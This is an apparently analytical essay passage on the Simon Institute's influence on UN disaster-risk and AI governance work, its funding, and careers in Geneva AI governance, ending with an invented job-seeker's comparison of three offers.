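The institute's best-documented project concerns a UN list of hazards. In its first year, the institute ran a workshop with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for about 30 researchers and officials. According to the institute, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council said afterwards that they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The two bodies later commissioned a literature review from Cambridge researchers to prepare a briefing note, as Sundaram and Mani (2025) recount in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. The institute paid for the review and for a survey of experts.

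*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts linked to UNDRR on which of the 302 hazards on the UN's list could escalate into a global catastrophe. Stauffer led the note and Seifert was a co-author. It uses 254 responses and ranks hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

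The ten hazards with the most agreement included pandemics and nuclear weapons, but also harmful algal blooms. This ranking is a poor guide to severity. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so a few like-minded specialists could put their own subject near the top. More usefully, respondents pointed out that the list had no entry for AI or for climate change as a whole, and the paper suggested that the UN consider these gaps when it updated the list.

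UNDRR and the Science Council began revising the hazard list in 2023. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part, and the new list has 281 hazards. *Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), by UNDRR and the International Science Council, lists two co-authors of the 2023 note, Jenty Kirsch-Wood and Anne-Sophie Stevance, among its contributors.

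So a small think tank reached the people who maintain a UN reference list about two years after a workshop. Its effect on the list is harder to establish. Kirsch-Wood and Stevance worked for the two bodies that own the list and would probably have contributed anyway. Even an AI entry in the new version would be weak evidence, because by 2025 almost anyone would have thought of AI without a survey.

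Digital Watch also credits the institute with the first UN report on existential risk and technology, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*. The report's central point is that risks from AI and biotechnology fall within the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disasters. This gives disaster officials a reason to work on AI under their existing mandate.

### What Stauffer wants from the UN

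A Fudan University centre in Shanghai published Xiao (2026), *Interview with Maxime Stauffer*, in March 2026. Stauffer seems to have given the interview in 2025, since he describes the Compact as adopted "last year". He names science, safety and access as the foundations of AI governance. The Panel would supply the science. For safety, he wants a worldwide verification regime, because nobody can now reliably check whether AI developers follow safety protocols. For access, he wants countries to share the value that AI creates and to invest in poorer countries' digital infrastructure, energy and education. He proposes, for example, letting official development aid pay for digital infrastructure and AI, which he says most aid rules now exclude.

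He considers the UN more legitimate than the early AI summits or the work of the G7 and the OECD, which rich countries largely drive. But he admits that progress is slow and uneven, and that most UN members have no tradition of governing advanced technology.

Stauffer is right about representation, but a verification regime would achieve little without the consent of the United States and China. He would presumably answer that talks matter most when trust is low. He told Xiao that governments increasingly treat dialogue as something to hold only once they agree. He also expected the Dialogue to be a place for negotiating universal norms, but its first session was not.

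### Whether there is time

Seifert told Aird that he saw most of the institute's potential impact "5-20 years down the line", which from 2021 meant 2026 to 2041. He named the reassessment of the UN's 2030 Agenda, its set of development goals, as one possible milestone.

Those dates look late now. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, governments will face the most important decisions at about the time the General Assembly reviews the Compact, and well before 2030.

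The UN has sped up somewhat. The Panel reports every year, whereas Oweke notes that major climate assessments take six to seven years. But a yearly report is still slow for a technology that might change a lot within a year.

A better reply draws on another point Seifert made in 2021, that governments can move quickly in a crisis, as they did with their budgets during the pandemic. He thought a hurried response was only safe if designs were already available or advisers were already working directly with policymakers. If a serious AI accident, or a deal between the United States and China, made many governments want verification rules in 2027, they would need draft rules and people whom several sides trust. The institute has had more than five years to prepare both. The forecast also assumes no substantial slowdown, and any slowdown that has to hold across borders will need diplomats who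 understand it. If the forecast is too early, the original schedule still works.

This is a good reason to keep such an institute running but a weaker reason to start a new one, because Seifert also wrote that newcomers have to "stand the test of time" before established people listen to them. Someone arriving in 2027 would have to rely on the trust that an existing organisation has built. The work that matters on a short schedule is also narrower than general training. It consists of draft texts, verification plans, and contacts in the governments that would have to agree to them.

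### Results and money

The founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show first signs of impact. They expected surveys and case studies to show that policymakers used their training and understood catastrophic risks better, that longtermists understood international policy better, that individuals improved their career plans, and that the institute's research could pass peer review. The board, which included the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the then head of the Cambridge centre, had full power to close the institute.

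The institute does not seem to have published the board's verdict or the reasons for it. The board presumably let the institute continue, since it is still running. The more systematic impact assessment that the founders promised for the third quarter of 2022 doesn't seem to be public either.

The best substitute is the Simon Institute's account of its first year, which describes its estimates of impact as "at best, educated guesses". The founders counted 18 events, 504 attendees and about 33 career-advice calls, but the attendance figures don't show what anyone learned or did differently. In peer review, one journal accepted a paper on computer models of policymaking and two others rejected papers.

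They also described a dinner for biosecurity researchers and senior diplomats, which cost them $6,000 to $7,000 including staff time. A grantmaker reportedly said it would have been worth about $50,000 to them. That suggests the researchers got something valuable, but it doesn't show whether a delegation changed its position.

A critic commenting on the review asked, "Does the UN actually matter?" He noted that the United States and Russia had agreed the New START nuclear treaty outside the UN, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. He also couldn't tell how much of the value of joint projects came from the institute. Seifert thanked him but said that a full reply was not the best use of his time. The critic later wrote that he had not been exactly wrong, but had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman" for people running a young organisation. His question about joint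 projects is still worth asking, though the hazards report shows how difficult it is to answer.

Funders hesitated at first, and the institute took in about CHF 144,000 in its first year. It requested roughly $600,000 from EA Funds, a group of effective altruist grantmaking funds, but received $46,000, mainly because it had little record of handling the risks of policy work. A Swiss government office and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface also agreed to give it grants. These grants are signs of local trust, but hardly independent ones, because the Swiss project came through board members, Stauffer worked at the Interface, and the Interface's director sat on the institute's board.

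The institute later received larger sums. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. The Future Fund's money came from the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. It is unclear whether the institute had to return any of its grant. EA Forum links to a lifetime fundraising history, which is a good first place for a donor or job applicant to look.

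Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, then recommended $1,461,194 over two years for general support, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* dates the grant to April 2024, so it would have run until about spring 2026. A grant of that size shows that a specialist funder found the plan promising, but it is weaker evidence of results, because funders and the institute share many beliefs about which risks matter.

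Confidentiality makes all of this harder, though officials speak more freely in closed meetings, where nobody will quote them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues that the think tank's unofficial talks with Tsinghua University let American and Chinese experts explore problems before their governments had settled positions. But Brookings is describing its own work, and the only trace of successful talks may be an idea that a government later presents as its own.

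Outsiders can still compare the institute's submissions with the texts that governments adopted, although a match may not show the institute's influence, because many groups ask for the same wording. It would be better to ask diplomats who attended the training what they did differently afterwards, and to ask the institute for referees who don't fund it or sit on its board. The institute could also publish the 2023 board review with names removed, which need not expose any private conversation.

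## Jobs in Geneva AI governance, and how to judge them

The Simon Institute has about ten staff and advertised at least six jobs in 2026. Its vacancies are a good place to start because they cover most of what Geneva's AI governance non-profits do, and the institute publishes its pay.

### What the Simon Institute was hiring for

In July the institute was looking for four specialists at CHF 100,000–140,000 a year, according to *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP*. The US AI policy specialist follows American policy and builds relationships useful for frontier AI diplomacy. The technical AI governance specialist is the in-house authority on frontier AI and explains technical developments to policymakers. One of the other two works on biological risks that AI could make worse, and the other on AI in defence, intelligence and strategic stability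 (roughly, whether rival powers have reasons to strike first).

Only one of these jobs is mainly technical. The security specialist also runs workshops and writes short briefs (Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Specialist, AI and International Security*), and the biosecurity specialist has similar duties (the board's *AIxBiosecurity Specialist*). Someone who wants to spend most of the week on research papers would probably be unhappy in either job.

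The institute pays someone to follow American policy, so it evidently doesn't think that knowing the UN is enough. The security post covers military questions that governments kept out of the Panel's and the Dialogue's mandates, so the institute's plans go beyond those two bodies.

The support jobs pay about as well. Early in the year the Simon Institute offered CHF 90,000–140,000 for a communications lead with at least five years' experience. About 60% of the job is writing and editing, including grant applications, and the rest is mostly running the website and other channels and helping with fundraising. The institute wanted someone who could talk competently with experts and keep sensitive work confidential. The first application took about 30 minutes and included a small work test.

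In June the Simon Institute offered CHF 104,017–137,200 and seven weeks' leave for a specialist to run its IT, staff systems and security, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operation & Systems Specialist*. The institute's *Operations Specialist / Manager* (2025) described a broader operations job that required fluent French and five years' experience in finance and administration. The institute would let the four specialists work remotely, so a "Geneva" job may not require moving there.

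The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) does similar work. It holds discreet meetings on military AI and, increasingly, on frontier AI, with officials, companies and technical experts. HD wanted four or five years' experience and an existing network in AI governance for its *Project Officer* post, which started in June 2026. The project officer drafts agendas, leads some sessions, helps write the resulting papers, and reports to donors. Pour Demain, a European think tank, works on EU rules for frontier models and is preparing the 2027 summit in Switzerland, according to its advert for a *(Senior) Operations Specialist*.

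### UN offices and universities

UN staff jobs are harder to get early in a career. ODET and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) each advertised an AI policy job in Geneva at P-4, a mid-level grade that usually requires seven years' experience. ODET's *Programme Management Officer, P4* runs projects, coordinates policy work and prepares reports. OHCHR's *Human Rights Officer* trains people, drafts parts of reports to the General Assembly and represents the office on digital technology. OHCHR wanted three years of policy work on how technology affects human rights, plus experience of lobbying governments and companies. A job site lists the pay as $167,658–216,160, which is probably more than the Simon Institute pays, even after conversion into francs. But OHCHR will extend the contract only if the mandate continues or funding is available.

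The Panel's experts are unpaid appointees, so nobody can plan a career around joining them. The paid work is in the secretariat that supports them and in organising the Dialogue. In spring 2026 the ITU advertised for a consultant to help prepare the Geneva meeting. The duties in its *Coordination Consultant* notice included drafting the agenda, preparing speakers, contacting governments and civil society, and writing up the sessions. The ITU wanted eight years' experience and offered CHF 8,000 a month for four months. A full year at that rate would pay less than the lowest specialist salary at the Simon Institute.

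ODET (or UNODET) has also looked for an individual contractor to research international AI governance. Not all of its AI jobs are in Geneva; in late 2025 it advertised for someone to lead its AI governance lab in Valencia. The United Nations' *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* notice offered a 364-day appointment and said that the UN might consider only internal candidates.

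The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which relies on voluntary funding, is a better prospect for researchers. Its new centre on AI, peace and security was looking for a research assistant, one of the few junior posts in the field. UNIDIR also had AI researcher jobs in Geneva with a closing date of 6 December 2026.

University staff do research and teach, and they publish under their own names. Some positions are close to the diplomacy. The United Nations University's *Science-Policy Visiting Fellow* (2026), a fellowship for the global South, paid CHF 5,500 a month for work on emerging technologies and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention.

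### Missions, and Tony Oweke's route

Staff at a permanent mission negotiate for a state, which think tank staff can't do. Most are career diplomats, who change posts every few years. Foreign services usually require citizenship and often recruit through a competition. A new diplomat can't count on being sent to Geneva, or on working on AI once there. Some missions also take on advisers for particular subjects.

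Oweke was one of these advisers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tony Oweke*, he interned at three organisations, including the African Union, and took master's degrees in international relations and political economy. He then joined Kenya's mission to the UN as an economic adviser, where he worked on tax cooperation and illicit financial flows and led negotiations on the budgets of UN agencies. He moved to digital policy only later, and negotiated the creation and design of the Panel and the Dialogue on behalf of 134 developing countries. He is now a research fellow on AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

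Oweke was an experienced negotiator before he worked on AI, which is probably why a large bloc could trust him with its position. His job also shows how much responsibility a mission can give one person when few colleagues know the subject. But the main negotiations took place in New York, and one successful career doesn't show how many other advisers never got such a chance.

### The ways in, and who can use them

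Students and people who graduated less than a year ago can apply for UN internships of two to six months. The UN Secretariat doesn't pay its interns, though other agencies may. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *Information note on the continued stay in Switzerland of staff members* (2025) puts basic living costs in Geneva at CHF 3,068 a month for one person. A six-month internship would therefore cost more than CHF 18,000 before travel, so many good candidates can't afford to take one.

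The Young Professionals Programme leads to paid entry-level UN jobs. Candidates take an exam, and the subjects change each year with the UN's staffing needs. The United Nations' 2025 *YPP Exam* notice for communications required applicants to have a first degree, be fluent in English or French and be 32 or younger, but did not require work experience. Only citizens of 47 countries could apply, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan, but not Britain, India or Kenya.

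Passing the exam doesn't guarantee a job. Successful candidates go on a list for three years and have to accept a post anywhere. Someone who applied in December 2025 faced interviews around June 2026 and could still be waiting in 2029, which is a long time for anyone who expects the important decisions about AI to come in 2027.

Junior Professional Officers (JPOs) have a more secure start because a donor government pays for a particular UN post. According to UNDP's *Who can apply*, applicants must usually be under 32 and have a master's degree and two years of paid work. In 2026 Germany took applications for a JPO post at ODET. The United Nations' *JPO in Programme Management* describes another post offered by Germany, in Geneva at the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum for discussing internet policy. That post lasts two years, with a possible third.

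The main obstacle is nationality. Italy had 47 posts in 2026, with 45 reserved for Italians and two for candidates from developing countries, according to UN DESA's *Opening of the Call for Applications for the Italian Junior Professional Officers* (2026). In February 2024 the UN programme had 380 people from 37 countries, funded by 28 governments, according to UN DESA (2024). So people of at least nine nationalities were funded by another country's government, but it is unwise to plan on being one of these exceptions.

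Swiss work permits matter more for think tanks than for the UN, whose staff have a special Swiss identity card instead. Citizens of the EU and of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) can move under a free-movement agreement. Anyone else needs an employer willing to apply, and the canton decides under strict conditions. There are a few exceptions:

- Switzerland has a simpler process for young professionals from 14 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. It allows up to 18 months of work, as the Graduate Institute (2023) in Geneva explains. Britain is on neither this list nor the EU and EFTA list.
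- People from outside the EU who graduate from a Swiss university can get a six-month permit to look for work. USI's *Work in Switzerland for international recent graduates* warns that they can't renew it. A personal blog, *Path to working permits for Swiss graduates*, adds that these graduates skip the test of whether a local could do the job but still count towards the yearly quotas. They should check this with the canton.
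- Spouses of UN and mission staff can get a permit outside the quotas, according to Sulliger (2026), in *The Ci working permit for legitimation cards holders*.

Studying in Geneva helps people make contacts but doesn't remove these limits. Non-Swiss master's students can work at most 15 hours a week during term, and nearly all internships in the city pay less than the minimum wage, according to the Graduate Institute's *Work regulation support & FAQs*.

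### The budget cuts

The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) puts the regular budget at $3.45 billion, about 7% lower than the year before, while *L'ONU ne prévoit pas de nouvelles coupes d'emplois, mais n'exclut rien* (La Télé, 2026) puts the cut at 9.2%. In July, Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, said he expected a stable budget for 2027 and no further planned job cuts if member states paid what they owed. Navarro argues that spending cuts don't solve the problem of unpaid dues, because the UN can approve a budget and still run short of cash for salaries.

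Ryder's reassurance also covered only part of the system. Dikanska (2026) reports in *UN agency's mass layoffs leave developing countries struggling to repay debt* that the UN's trade and development agency was laying off more than 10% of its staff in September. The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts* reports that the refugee agency's budgeted posts fall 47%, from 16,126 in 2025 to 8,540 in 2027.

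AI jobs have held up better than refugee work, since UN offices were still advertising them throughout 2026. But newcomers now compete with people who already know how the UN works. World Radio Switzerland's *Laid off UN workers struggle in private sector* reports that more than 1,300 aid workers, consultants and UN staff have lost jobs in Geneva since the start of 2025. The Swiss foreign ministry thinks the real number is higher. *As UN jobs disappear, foreign graduates struggle to stay in Geneva* (Dikanska, 2026) reports that international students hoping to start at the UN are among the worst affected.

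Losing a UN job can also mean losing the right to live in Switzerland. Staff have two months to find another job or arrange a permit, and interns have two weeks. EU and EFTA citizens can then apply for a six-month permit to look for work. Other foreigners need an employer to apply for a permit on their behalf. Recruiters told World Radio Switzerland that Swiss companies struggle to understand UN CVs.

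### Geneva or a national capital

The field is small. Employers advertised at least a dozen AI governance jobs in or around Geneva in 2026, half of them at the Simon Institute. There were certainly others, but someone with narrow requirements could easily wait a year for a suitable opening.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, publishes separate career reviews of diplomacy, AI governance and policy, and China-related AI safety. The distinction is useful because working on AI policy for a government is often a different job from representing it abroad. Diplomats in Geneva usually speak on instructions from their governments. An official who writes those instructions can influence every forum the country attends, as well as the country's own laws. Unlike a Geneva think tank, which can only persuade, a government can also order companies to do things.

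That argument is strongest for Americans. An American who can get a job on frontier AI policy in Washington should probably take it over a similar job in Geneva, because the United States has most of the computing power and the leading companies. The main reason to hesitate is that the current administration rejects global AI governance, so an official in Washington may have little room to work on it. For a citizen of a small state, Geneva can be the better choice, because the ministry at home may have nobody working on AI, and an adviser at the country's Geneva mission may end up writing most of its position.

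The Simon Institute's founders argued the opposite in 2021, saying that people like them were neglecting the UN. That was a good reason to send the first few people, but it is weaker for the next applicant, who should ask what would happen if the employer hired the runner-up instead. If the ITU had done so for its consultancy, the Dialogue would probably have gone much the same way, since Geneva has plenty of experienced conference organisers looking for work. Someone who has tested frontier models and can explain the results to a diplomat is harder to replace.

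Some of what people learn in Geneva is useful elsewhere. Oweke used his negotiating skills in tax, then in AI, and then at a think tank. Drafting, explaining evidence and knowing what other governments want would also help in a ministry or a national AI institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Knowledge of UN budgets and procedures is much less useful outside the UN.

Research groups elsewhere may lead to a wider range of jobs. Former staff and fellows of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have gone into government, think tanks, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to GovAI's *Visiting Position*. GovAI chose these examples, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. People can also work on international coordination outside Geneva, as the Safe AI Forum's nine people do in Britain and the United States.

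Confidential work is a career risk, because after two years of closed meetings a person may have nothing to show a future employer. Candidates should ask in the interview which papers will carry their name, and who outside the organisation could vouch for their work. If the employer can't answer either question, the candidate has to take it largely on trust that the job will help their career.

### An invented candidate

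Clara is an invented candidate, a 29-year-old German with a master's degree in computer science. She has spent three years testing language models for a software company in Munich. She speaks fluent English but poor French. She is considering the technical job at the Simon Institute, a German-funded JPO post at ODET, and an AI policy job at a federal ministry in Berlin.

The institute would use her skills immediately. She could explain to a dozen missions why a model that can detect when it is being tested is hard to evaluate, and her lack of French would matter little. As an EU citizen, she could move to Geneva easily, or stay in Munich. But some of the other applicants would come from AI safety organisations and know the technical material as well as she does, so the institute might lose little if she turned the job down.

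She meets the usual requirements for the JPO post, but has only a few years before she reaches the age limit. Because Germany pays for the post, UN budget cuts would be less likely to end it early, although they would make it harder to stay on afterwards. She would learn from the inside how the UN works, and might help to prepare a Dialogue. But she would spend much of her time on project plans and meeting papers, which wouldn't need her experience of testing models. If she applied in the next round, she might not start until after the Dialogue in May 2027.

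The ministry would probably pay less than the institute, and it might move Clara to broadband policy after a year. But ministries hire many lawyers and political scientists, few of whom have tested an AI model. Germany votes in the General Assembly, helps fund the Panel and negotiates EU law. If Clara persuaded her minister to support common reporting of AI incidents, German diplomats could argue for it in Geneva, New York and Brussels.

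Clara should take the ministry job if Berlin confirms in writing that she will work on frontier AI. If it won't, the institute is the better choice, provided she can publish some of her work. The JPO post comes third unless ODET assigns her to the Panel's secretariat, where her technical background would be useful.

With a Kenyan passport, she couldn't have taken the Young Professionals exam in 2025, and most JPO posts would be closed to her. The institute could hire her to work from Nairobi, but to employ her in Geneva it would need a permit under the strict rules for non-Europeans. A job as an adviser at Kenya's mission would then be worth more than any of the three, even if she had to spend her first two years working on tax.
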